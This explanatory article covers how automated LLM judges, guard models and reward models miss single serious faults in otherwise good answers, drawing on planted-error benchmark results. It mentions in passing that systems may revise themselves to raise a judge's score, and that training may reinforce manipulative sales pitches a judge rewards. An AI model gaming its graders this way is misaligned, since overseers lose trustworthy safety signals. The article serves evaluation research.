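# Why automated judges pass good answers that contain one serious violation

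## What is a localized violation, and how do automated judges grade an answer?

Language models write far more text than people have time to check, so developers use other language models, called judges, to grade it. The practice spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agree with each other. But that figure is an average over many answers, and a judge can do well on average while repeatedly making the same kind of mistake, such as passing a long, fluent, helpful answer that contains a single serious fault.

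Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to look after a toddler with a fever. The answer has 40 sentences and 900 words. It explains how to take a temperature in the armpit, how much fluid to offer, what dehydration looks like and which symptoms require an ambulance. Every sentence is sound except the 23rd, which says, "If she is uncomfortable, half an adult aspirin will bring the temperature down."

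That sentence is bad advice. *High temperature (fever) in children*, a page for parents from the NHS, the British health service, rules out aspirin for anyone under 16. For a child in discomfort, it suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen, after checking that the medicine suits the child. The concern with aspirin is Reye's syndrome, a very rare condition that can follow flu or chickenpox and cause serious brain problems. Its exact cause is unknown, but the NHS's *Reye's syndrome* page links it to aspirin in children. According to the RCPCH, the professional body for British children's doctors, UK rules have since October 2003 required every aspirin product to carry a warning against use under 16 except on a doctor's advice. Any one toddler given aspirin would probably come to no harm, but a competent nurse would still correct the sentence.

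Two variants of the same answer contain different violations. The first replaces the aspirin sentence with a false statistic: "95% of toddler fevers are gone within twelve hours." (The NHS figure is one to four days.) The second replaces it with a sales pitch: "Parents who trust an ordinary thermometer find out too late, so order a FeverGuard patch tonight." FeverGuard is an invented product, and an ordinary digital thermometer from a supermarket is good enough. The pitch works by frightening the parent, so it would be dishonest even if every word about the patch were true.

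Each of these is a localized violation, a breach of a safety, truth or honesty requirement confined to one sentence or step of an otherwise good answer. A rough test is whether deleting that sentence leaves a good answer. An answer that recommends aspirin, antibiotics and a cold bath in muddled prose fails this test. It is also much easier to grade, because a judge that overlooks one fault will soon reach another. The earlier aspirin answer has only one faulty sentence in 40, so a judge that overlooks it has no other fault to find.

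A violation can be confined to one sentence even if that sentence would be acceptable in answer to a different question. Half an aspirin is unremarkable advice for a feverish adult, but it is dangerous for the toddler in the question.

### What each form of grading returns

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a function that takes an answer, some criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, sometimes with an explanation. The result can take several forms, and each can fail to reflect the aspirin sentence in a different way.

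The simplest grading method is a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the judge to read the question and answer, rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, write out its reasoning, and end with one integer. The fever answer is very helpful, very clear, and accurate in 39 of its 40 sentences, so it could easily get an 8. Even if the judge's reasoning mentions the aspirin, a results table that stores only the score will omit it. In a similar case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program with production credentials hardcoded in its source code. The program also silently discarded every error in its parsing step, which the judge praised as defensive.

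In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and returns the better one, or a tie. The verdict is relative, so a detailed answer with the aspirin sentence can beat a sparse one without it. If both answers recommend aspirin, the judge still has to pick one or call a tie, because the format has no option for rejecting both.

Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. On a small set of maths problems, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Those models are old now, but a reference should still help a judge catch wrong answers. It helps less with fever advice if the reference recommends paracetamol and never mentions aspirin, because nothing in it contradicts an answer that recommends aspirin.

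A rubric splits the verdict into criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, pairs each case with 30 yes-or-no criteria that physicians wrote. The grading model receives the case, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false with a short rationale. A criterion such as "does not recommend aspirin" may well catch a buried fault, but only if somebody thought of aspirin beforehand. The results then go into a total, where a single serious failure is hard to notice. Physicians' own answers to a sample of the cases met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average, and eleven leading models met between 40% and 52%, so a typical model answer already fails 14 to 18 criteria. With equal weights, recommending a dangerous drug lowers the total only as much as leaving out a pleasantry. *ClinConsensus* acknowledges this and leaves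 weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, weights its criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and that the score is the sum divided by the largest possible positive total. An answer can lose ten points for a harmful recommendation and earn them back on other criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench averages alongside a factuality measure that isn't based on totals, where any error counts against the response.

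Guard models have a narrower job. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) defines a guard model as a function that labels a text safe or unsafe. When it checks an answer, the text is the user's question and the answer joined together. There is no score to average, so averaging can't hide a violation, but a single label still has to cover all 40 sentences. The label also depends on a written policy. Chehbouni and colleagues list the usual categories: violence, hate speech, sexual content, weapons, illicit substances, suicide and crime. Well-meant aspirin advice and a made-up statistic fit none of these, so a guard model could apply its policy correctly and still label the fever answer safe.

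The last kind of judge is the reward model, which developers use mainly in training. It scores an answer to a question with a single number, and it learns to do this from examples of which answers people (or other models) preferred. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that, unlike a judge that works from a written prompt, a reward model usually gives no explanation, and its criteria are whatever its training data implied. If the people who compared fever answers overlooked the aspirin, the model had no examples from which to learn that aspirin matters, and nobody can tell this from the score.

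### Recall, precision and false alarms

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of how well a judge catches such faults. Suppose two judges grade 1,000 answers about childhood illness, 10 of which contain one localized violation each. One judge passes every answer. The other flags 7 of the 10 violating answers and wrongly flags 30 of the 990 clean ones.

| | Passes everything | Flags 37 answers |
|---|---|---|
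| Violating answers flagged (of 10) | 0 | 7 |
| Clean answers flagged (of 990) | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Recall | 0% | 70% |
| Precision | undefined | 19% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 3% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and the judge that does nothing wins on it, with 990 correct verdicts out of 1,000. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, 7 out of 10 for the judge that does some work. The false alarm rate is the share of clean answers that it flags, 30 out of 990. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 7 out of 37. (The judge that passes everything raises no flags, so it has no precision to compute.)

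Real systems can behave like the left-hand column. Chen and colleagues tested ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model from Google, on short safe and unsafe samples embedded in harmless text. At total lengths of about 16,000 and 32,000 words, it labelled every sample safe, so its recall on unsafe samples was 0% and its accuracy on safe samples was 100%. If one item in a hundred were unsafe, its overall accuracy would be 99%.

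Recall and the false alarm rate have to be read together, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. In *CompliBench* (2026), a test of whether judges detect broken rules in customer-service dialogues, the best reward model caught about half the violations but also flagged about 40% of the compliant turns. Tossing a coin would give a recall and a false alarm rate of 50% each.

Precision can mislead because it depends on how common violations are. If the judge from the right-hand column grades a test set where 500 of 1,000 answers contain a violation, with the same recall and false alarm rate, it flags 350 violating answers and about 15 clean ones. Its precision rises from 19% to 96%, even though the judge hasn't improved. Planted-error tests, in which researchers insert a known fault into a good answer and check whether the judge reacts, often contain many more faults than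 ordinary traffic does. High precision on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a reviewer would see in practice.

### Four causes that look alike

When a judge gives the aspirin answer 8 out of 10, there are four main possible explanations. The scoring rule may be at fault, if the judge identifies the aspirin as dangerous but the formula lets the strengths of the other 39 sentences outweigh it. There may be a halo effect, in which the quality of the other sentences leads the judge to rate the aspirin sentence less harshly than it would in a worse answer. There may be length bias, in which the judge gives credit for 900 words regardless of their content, and that credit offsets the deduction. Or there may be dilution, in which the judge misses the aspirin because it takes up only 13 of the 900 words and the rest are harmless.

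All four can produce the same score of 8, so they are easy to confuse. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate them. If the judge's reasoning identifies the aspirin as a serious violation but the score stays at 8, the scoring rule is suspect. If the judge flags the aspirin only after the other 39 sentences are rewritten clumsily, with the same advice and length, that points to a halo. If adding repetition raises the score of an answer with no violation, that is length bias. If the judge starts to flag the aspirin once most of the harmless sentences are cut, dilution is the likely cause. That cut also removes some of the good impression, so halo and dilution are probably the hardest pair to separate.

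Published cases rarely separate the possible causes this clearly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes judges misled by answers that were long, well structured and rich in background but didn't address the question. Because the answers were both long and polished, the cause could be a halo effect, length bias or both. The program with the silent error handling is a little more informative. The judge commented on the faulty passage and praised it, so neither dilution nor averaging can explain that part of the verdict. A halo effect could explain it, or the judge may not have known what the code would do when it ran.

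A fifth possible explanation is ignorance, which any serious test has to rule out first. If a judge accepts "give a toddler half an aspirin" when it sees only the question and that sentence, it lacks the relevant medical knowledge, and changing the scoring rule or the length of the text will not help. A judge that passes this check may still misgrade the full answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues show an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when they posed it separately but graded wrongly when it could see the candidate answers. They concluded that the answers had misled it.

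### What a missed violation costs

A chatbot user who gets one bad sentence has one bad sentence. A judge's miss spreads further, because developers act on verdicts in bulk.

The most direct route is training, where developers use judges to choose which answers a model should learn from and use the scores as rewards. One of the baseline methods in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) converts a judge's rating into a reward by a linear formula. Under such a formula, an aspirin answer rated 8 gets almost as much reward as a clean answer rated 9. If the judge misses the aspirin, the two answers get the same reward and training does not discourage it. The sales pitch is a worse case because a judge may score its urgency favorably, and training will then produce more of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is mostly about this danger in systems that revise themselves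 to raise a judge's score.

If a judge detects only the richness of answers, it will also rank a model that writes richer answers but recommends aspirin in one of every hundred above a plainer, safer model, and customers will choose models based on that ranking.

Developers also use automated judges when preparing to release a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI described using language models as graders to check that the model's outputs were not unsafe under its policies. Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and labelled the results automatically. The accuracy of the resulting violation rates depends on the labeller. Suppose 10 in 1,000 answers contain a violation. The judge with 70% recall from the table would flag 37 answers, most of them false alarms, and would miss three real violations.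 The judge that passes everything would flag none, even if the next model recommended aspirin in every answer.

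## How often do judges miss one planted error, and which kinds do they miss most?

Researchers can't tell from a judge's everyday verdicts how many bad sentences it misses, because nobody has a list of them. In a planted-error test, they have that list because they inserted the errors themselves. In a large 2024 test, judges missed more than half of the planted errors on average. Studies from 2026 report some far better results and some about as bad, in several cases for the same models. Most of the difference seems to come from the task the judge was given.

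### Planting an error

To test a judge, we can write two versions of the fever answer. In the sound version, the 23rd sentence recommends children's paracetamol. The other version replaces the paracetamol with half an adult aspirin and keeps the other 39 sentences the same. Several people read both versions and say whether the change deserves a lower mark. The judge then scores each version separately. If it gives the sound answer a 9 and the aspirin answer a 6, it has caught the error. If it gives both a 9, it has missed the error.

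Only the difference between the two scores counts, so it matters little if the judge is generous overall or the original answer has small flaws. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, where they took their original answers from GPT-4-turbo and checked only a quarter by hand.

GPT-4-turbo also wrote the planted errors, and it sometimes made the wrong kind of change or described an error it had never put into the text. Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the altered answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences, and accepted a change as an error only if they thought it deserved a penalty.

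A test of automated judges needs harmless edits as well as planted errors. Harmless edits, such as a paraphrase or a switch from paragraphs to bullet points, should not change the score. Without them, a judge that lowers its score whenever the wording changes would seem to catch every planted error, even if it recognized none of them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this requirement into two numbers. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) for the same text after an edit. Then:

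- S is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit is harmless.
- R is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

R is close to recall, and 1 − S is close to a false alarm rate. A judge that gives everything an 8 has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither judge is useful, and averaging S and R gives 0.5 for both. Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so you can't infer R from S. Most research on judges' biases measures S, by checking whether verdicts shift with length, formatting or the order of the candidates, so a judge could do perfectly on all of those checks and still give the aspirin answer a 9.

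Harmless edits are hard to write. Chen and colleagues wanted edits that made a scientific claim longer without changing what it claimed, but their generating model added filler such as "as is well known", which introduces a new claim that the finding is well known. In 31 of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the strength of the claim had changed. Three rewrites of the prompt didn't fix this, but an automatic filter for a list of such phrases reduced the number to 5 in 46. The annotators still disagreed about whether naming a thing more precisely changes a claim, so the researchers dropped their two length-changing controls.

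### What judges missed in 2024

FBI, a test by Doddapaneni and colleagues, has 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 with a planted error and 516 harmless controls. The errors fall into 22 categories under four headings: writing, factual accuracy, following instructions and reasoning. The five judges were GPT-4-turbo, a Gemini model, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, and Prometheus 2, which its developers had trained specifically to grade. All five are obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

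What counted as a miss depended on the form of grading. With a single score, the judge missed an error if the damaged answer got the same score as the original. In a pairwise comparison, it missed the error if it failed to choose the original. With a reference answer, it missed the error if it gave the damaged answer full marks. These are GPT-4-turbo's results, with the four headings combined in proportion to their number of errors:

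| Form of grading | Planted errors missed | Harmless edits it reacted to |
|---|---|---|
| One score, with an explanation | 48% | 29% |
| One score, with a rubric | 67% | 4% |
| Pairwise, with a stated criterion and rules | 49% | 28% |
| One score, against a reference answer | 21% | 37% |

The paper reports that even the best judges missed more than half of the errors on average, though GPT-4-turbo missed slightly under half with its best prompts. The other judges generally did worse when they had no reference answer. Claude 3 Opus, for example, missed 84% of the factual errors when it gave a single score with an explanation.

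The rubric made the judge change its score less often for any reason, so it missed more planted errors but also reacted to fewer harmless edits. The scale probably contributed. The rubric prompts asked for a score from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to take off marks for one bad sentence, and widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly. With the plain prompt, the judge caught 46% of factual errors and reacted to 29% of harmless edits, a gap of 17 points. With the rubric prompt, it caught 27% and reacted to 4%, a gap of 23 points. By that measure, the rubric judge was somewhat better at telling damage from rewording, but the comparison is rough because many of the harmless edits paraphrased a whole answer, while most planted errors were smaller changes.

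A coarse scale also makes "missed" ambiguous, because a judge might notice one misspelled word in a good essay and reasonably decide that it isn't worth a whole mark. In some written explanations, judges identified an error that their score didn't reflect, but most of the missed errors didn't appear in the explanations either.

When GPT-4-turbo compared pairs of answers without explaining its verdicts, it also missed most of the writing errors, picking the original over the damaged version for only 141 of 528. Its most common mistake was to call the two answers equally good, which it did 318 times. In the other 69 cases, its verdict depended on the order of the answers. It never preferred the damaged answer in both orders.

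The categories differ enormously. The table gives a selection, for GPT-4-turbo with the single-score prompt that missed least:

| Planted error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Incoherent text | 10% |
| Number copied wrongly from the question | 14% |
| Wrong formula, such as 2πr for πr² | 22% |
| Wrong calculation | 23% |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44% |
| Fact turned into its opposite | 46% |
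| Fact swapped for a similar one, such as magnetism for electricity | 51% |
| Wrong number, such as 1887 for 1987 | 59% |
| Important fact removed | 64% |
| Events or steps in the wrong order | 75% |
| Misspelling | 80% |
| Unwarranted assumption about the request | 85% |

The judge usually caught errors it could check with arithmetic. The exception was a wrong final answer after correct working, which it missed about twice as often as a mistake in the working. Perhaps the judge checks the final answer less carefully after a run of correct steps, as a human reader might.

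Two of the fever answer's violations resemble error types in the table. Replacing paracetamol with aspirin swaps a fact for a similar one, a type of error that GPT-4-turbo missed about half the time. The false claim that 95% of fevers are gone within twelve hours is a wrong number, a type it missed 59% of the time. The thermometer sales pitch matches none of the 22 categories, because none covers manipulation.

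### Why a reference answer helped

GPT-4-turbo's miss rate fell to 11% for factual errors and 4% for reasoning errors when it was given a reference answer. A judge with a reference can check the answer against it instead of having to supply the correct fact itself.

But the reference in this test was the original answer, before the researchers planted the error. The two texts otherwise matched word for word, so the task was little more than finding where they differed. In real use, a reference for the fever question would be another expert's advice, with its own order, wording and choice of topics. It would differ from even a sound answer in hundreds of places, and the aspirin error would add only one more difference.

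The definition of a miss made this form of grading look better than it was too, since a judge that never gives full marks can't miss anything. Llama 3 70B, which rarely gave full marks, missed only 1% to 5% of the errors under each heading, but it also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmless edits, compared with 37% for GPT-4-turbo.

Even with this nearly ideal reference, GPT-4-turbo missed 49% of the failures to follow instructions. A reference shows one answer that meets the request, but not which of its features the user required, so the judge may treat a missing format or an extra paragraph as a matter of taste.

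### Noticing an error and locating it

Mathematics is convenient for planting errors because there is less room to argue about what's wrong. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 solutions to competition-style problems. Each solution typically had 13 steps, and human annotators had approved every one. A language model then rewrote a step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025.

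In the first task, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the altered steps, o4-mini 92% and DeepSeek-V3.1 95%. But DeepSeek's lead disappears when the original, correct steps are counted too, because it rejected 30% of them, while the other two rejected 10% or 11%.

In the second task, the judge read the whole solution and had to name the faulty step or report that there was none. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. They named the correct step in only 56% (DeepSeek-V3.1), 58% (GPT-4.1) and 68% (o4-mini) of the altered solutions.

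Given 100 altered solutions and 100 sound ones, GPT-4.1 would flag 89 of the altered solutions and identify the right step in 58 of them. It would also flag 55 of the sound solutions, so many of the 89 could be false alarms that happened to fall on a solution with a real error. A test that only checks whether the judge flags an altered solution would count all 89 as successes. Requiring the judge to locate the error exposes this problem, although it's a little harsh on near misses. Between 76% and 81% of the alarms on altered solutions were within two steps of the planted error, and the judges tended to pick a step that was too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

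These judges flagged too much, whereas GPT-4-turbo let too much through in the 2024 test. The prompt probably explains much of the difference, because asking a judge to find the faulty step suggests that there is one, while asking it to rate an answer for quality doesn't.

The wording of the error also mattered. When o4-mini saw the altered step directly, it caught 93% of the changed numbers and 95% of the changed operators, such as plus and minus signs. It caught only 81% of the looser rewrites, though there were just 37 of those. The altered steps it accepted contained much less mathematical notation on average and often used procedural phrases such as "substitute" and "just need". Fever advice contains almost no notation, so the 92% figure is probably too high for the aspirin case.

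Mittal and Arike didn't report a human check of every altered step. They argue that the errors are real, but their evidence is indirect and includes the fact that all three judges caught 80% of them in the first task. A few of the remaining 20% of altered steps may not have been wrong.

### Searching for faults without a description

A judge that grades a chatbot usually isn't told that an answer contains a fault, let alone what kind. *JuICE* (2026) comes closer to this situation than the planted-error tests because it uses errors that models made on their own. It covers 1,050 long answers to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models marked cultural and linguistic errors in each answer. A marked passage stayed in the dataset only if every native speaker who reviewed it agreed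 that it was an error.

This left 7,470 errors, or about seven per answer. Some are plain mistakes of fact or grammar. Others are errors only a local reader would notice, such as a character in a story set in Bangladesh going to a coffee shop instead of a roadside tea stall.

Ten judges then had to find the errors with only a general description of what to look for. The best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 55% of the marked errors (its recall). Only 46% of the passages it flagged matched a marked error (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 found fewer of the marked errors, with a recall of 36%, but had a higher precision of 55%.

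Those recall figures may be too high for some judges, because earlier Gemini and GPT models helped mark the errors and their successors would tend to spot the same ones. When *JuICE* counted only errors people had found, no judge caught more than 48% of them. The precision figures are probably too low, because the annotators missed some real errors and a judge may have lost points for flagging them.

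In a second version of the task, the judges assessed one sentence at a time, with the rest of the answer visible. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 85% of the sentences but caught only 24% of those that contained an error (its recall). Most sentences contained no error, so its accuracy was high despite the misses, as it was for the judge that passed every answer about childhood illness.

Judges have a different kind of trouble with much longer outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces LongJudgeBench, a benchmark whose outputs average about 9,250 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. The outputs include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, chains of reasoning and medical reviews. None of them contain planted errors. For most tasks, the benchmark measures whether a judge prefers the same output as human experts.

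Across eight judge configurations, each tested with four levels of help, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average. Picking at random between two outputs would give 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67%. GPT-4o-mini without help scored 39%; judges could score below 50% because ties counted as wrong.

Experts may prefer one report to another for many reasons, so these figures don't measure how often judges miss a single fault. One task comes close, because it asks whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning is correct. Judges averaged 55% on it without help and 82% with a reference. Across all the tasks, adding a reference raised agreement only from 53% to 58%. A reference seems to help most when the fault contradicts something in it, which fits the 2024 results.

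In one benchmark case, a judge also failed because it lacked knowledge. A user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a recent release from Anthropic. Most of the 14,000-token answer was about a different streaming feature with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

### Checking one stated requirement

The best results come from judges with a much narrower task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 judges whether a long output met a single yes-or-no requirement. About two thirds of the 2,458 checks concerned research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and the rest concerned logs of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens.

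One example from the study resembles the aspirin answer. A hidden instruction tells a coding assistant never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule to the user. When the user asks for a secret key, the assistant correctly refuses, but it explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. This violates the requirement that the assistant not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passed the reply because the assistant hadn't revealed any secrets, which was true but irrelevant to that requirement.

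Such mistakes were fairly rare among the strongest judges. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on requirements that the output met and its accuracy on requirements that the output broke. A judge that passes everything gets 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on coding logs. People measured against the same final labels averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, roughly the same as the best judges.

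That accuracy is still too low to rely on the judge alone when violations are rare. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 94.7% of violating answers and the same share of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain a violation, the judge catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 52 clean answers, so roughly one flag in six is correct.

Judges also score lower on some kinds of requirement than their average suggests. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% for requirements about format and 86.4% for requirements about logic. On coding logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% for questions about planning and 72.1% for questions about tool use. Checking a requirement about tools can require tracing every relevant call through tens of thousands of tokens, which is much more work than checking a heading.

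The researchers also made the questions as clear as they could by dropping requirements that depended on taste, combined several conditions or needed missing information. This is sensible for testing judges, but in real use somebody still has to think in advance to ask about aspirin.

### Which violations are hardest to catch

Judges are most consistently weak at noticing missing material. In the 2024 test, GPT-4-turbo failed to penalize 64% of the answers from which the researchers had removed an important fact, and 99% when it used a rubric. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from their solutions and asked the judges to rate from 0 to 4 how completely the reasoning was laid out. The judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing. In *JuICE*, the six best judges found 19% to 31% of the places where an answer left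 out essential cultural context, compared with 38% to 69% of the factual errors about a culture.

To catch an omission, the judge has to work out what a complete answer would contain and identify what is missing, because there is no bad sentence to flag. An omission isn't strictly a localized violation, since deleting a sentence can't fix it. But an answer that recommends ibuprofen for the toddler and leaves out the advice to check that it suits her could do as much harm as one with a bad sentence in it.

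Changes in how strongly a text states its claims are also easy to miss. Chen and colleagues distinguished two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. Suppose a small trial supports the sentence "This syrup may shorten fevers in toddlers." Changing "toddlers" to "children" widens the claim's scope, because the trial didn't include older children. Changing "may shorten" to "shortens" raises the claim's strength, because it is still about toddlers but is more certain than the trial justifies.

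Three annotators reviewed 478 edits of this sort, including harmless controls, without knowing which version was the original or what the edit was meant to do. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect. Seven judges then gave each claim a graded score. The researchers chose the cutoff between verdicts so that they could compare the judges at similar rates of reaction to harmless edits.

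Edits that should have changed the judges' verdicts did so only 32% of the time, while harmless changes to format, tone or clause order changed them 3% to 8% of the time. Scope edits changed about 38% of verdicts and strength edits about 26%, and the rate was higher for scope edits with all seven judges. Adding a stronger quantifier such as "all" changed 45% of verdicts, compared with 24% for adding an intensifier such as "substantially" and 21% for removing a hedge such as "may".

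It would be natural to suspect that strength edits are just vaguer. The annotators didn't find them so: they agreed with one another about 89% of the time on strength and 90% on scope. The comparison has another useful feature, which is that the texts were single claims. There were no 39 good sentences around the bad one, so dilution can't account for the misses, and neither can a halo from the surrounding text. Judges seem to pass some kinds of violation even when the violation is all there is to read. (The exact rates depend on the cutoff. A more sensitive one would catch more overclaims and react to more harmless edits.)

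This suggests that judges may also miss the sales pitch in the fever answer, since "Parents who trust an ordinary thermometer find out too late" persuades mainly through unearned certainty and alarm. In the closest findings from *JuICE*, judges were also generally worse at catching a phrase with the wrong associations, such as jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it suggests funerals, than at catching a wrong fact. Neither study directly tests scare tactics or concealed advertising, so the comparison is only suggestive.

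None of these studies measures how often a judge catches one dangerous recommendation, such as the aspirin sentence, in an otherwise sound medical answer. The 2024 test has errors of the same form, but a judge might react more strongly to a swapped drug than to a swapped physics term, because a child could come to harm. It might also react less strongly if the drug is familiar and suits most adults.

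### Why the rates differ so much

The obvious explanation for the spread is that some studies used better judges. Several models appear in more than one of the 2026 studies, though, which makes it possible to hold the judge fixed and look at the task:

| Judge | Recall in an open search for errors (*JuICE*) | Agreement with experts on long outputs, without help (LongJudgeBench) | Balanced accuracy on one stated requirement, research reports (Peng and colleagues) |
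|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | – | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | – | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39% | – | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 61% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | 59% | 90.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 59% | 92.2% |

The columns measure different things, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless. Still, each of these models looks fairly reliable when asked a precise question but unreliable when it has to find faults or assess a whole document.

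Part of the gap exists because some questions are more open to dispute than others. Whether a tea stall would suit a story better than a coffee shop is more debatable than whether a report cites a given date, and human experts wouldn't reach 95% on the first kind of question. But a more precise question probably also helps, because a judge given a stated requirement can look for a violation without first having to think of what might be wrong.

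A general hint doesn't seem to have the same effect. *JuICE* gave Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model in the study, definitions of the error categories and worked examples. Its recall rose from 34% to 39%, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%. Examples can also make a judge more likely to miss the kinds of error they leave out. When the examples showed only plain mistakes of fact and language, recall fell in four of the five subtler categories. A safety prompt whose only examples are about violence and weapons might likewise make a judge miss more well-meant but bad advice about medicines, although none of these studies tested that.

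The age of the model does matter within a single task. On Peng and colleagues' research reports, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 51.6%, barely better than chance, while Qwen3.5 9B, a model of about the same size from 2026, scored 88.1%. The judges in the 2024 test were much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, so they had less room to improve, but current models probably no longer miss half of those 1,884 errors. None of the newer studies repeats that test, so we don't know how many errors current models would miss with its single-score prompt, which is still a common way to grade an answer.

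## Why does a judge that notices the violation still pass the answer?

A judge may pass the fever answer because it missed the aspirin, or it may write that aspirin is unsafe for a toddler and still give the answer an 8. Tests that plant errors in answers usually count both as misses, although Doddapaneni and colleagues found some explanations that named an error that the score didn't reflect. The two failures need different fixes. More careful reading would help a judge that missed the aspirin, but a judge that noticed the problem needs a better way to turn its findings into a verdict.

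### Naming the error and awarding the marks

The clearest examples come from school mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in 2025 exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts marked every answer step by step. Four automated judges then marked the same answers using the reference solution and the marking scheme. Their prompt required them to go through the student's steps and identify what was right and wrong before giving a score.

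Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two best judges, gave the same mark as the expert 38% of the time and was at least two marks off 29% of the time. A second person who re-marked 50 of the answers matched the first mark on 82% of them and was never two marks off, so the marking scheme wasn't unusually vague.

One 14-mark problem required students to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period and prove an inequality about it. A student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so everything after that line concerned the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 marks, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini had applied the teachers' convention of error carried forward, which gives credit for later steps that would be right if not for the earlier mistake. On another problem, Gemini noted that the student had checked a pattern only for the first few terms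 and then summed a series incorrectly, but it gave the answer 10 marks, while the expert gave it 5.

Gemini found the mistake but marked it more generously than the expert's marking scheme, which it was supposed to follow. Under that scheme, the mistake invalidated the later proofs. Error carried forward is a respectable convention, and a different exam board might have given the first student more than 2.

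Of Gemini's 64 large disagreements with the experts, Mao and colleagues attributed 26 to how heavily to penalize an error, 20 to gaps in logic, and 18 to skipped or unconventional steps. These categories don't show whether Gemini had named the error, so we can't tell from them how often it noticed a violation and still passed the answer. In two other published examples, Gemini gave students credit for work they hadn't written down, once because the final answer was right.

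When the researchers added a separate verification step to the prompt, Gemini's share of large disagreements rose from 29% to 35%. Judges did better on solutions written by language models, where Gemini was two or more marks off in 13% of cases. That figure is probably the better guide to how accurately a judge would grade a chatbot's answers.

### Mistaking the fault for a strength

A judge can also notice a fault and approve of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which also describes the judge that called silent error handling defensive and praised it, reports that a language model scored 54 collections of code from 1 to 5 on four qualities and overall. One of them, a backend service, reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave its robustness a 1, but the judge gave it a 4 and praised the package's conventional naming.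 Another program never closed its event subscriptions, and the judge gave it a 4 while the expert gave it a 2.

The judge may have overlooked the faults in those two programs, since its recorded praise for the first was about something else. It did notice the faulty error handling but recorded it as good practice. Changing the scoring formula would not have helped there, because the formula had no low score to act on.

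### Notes that never reach the decision

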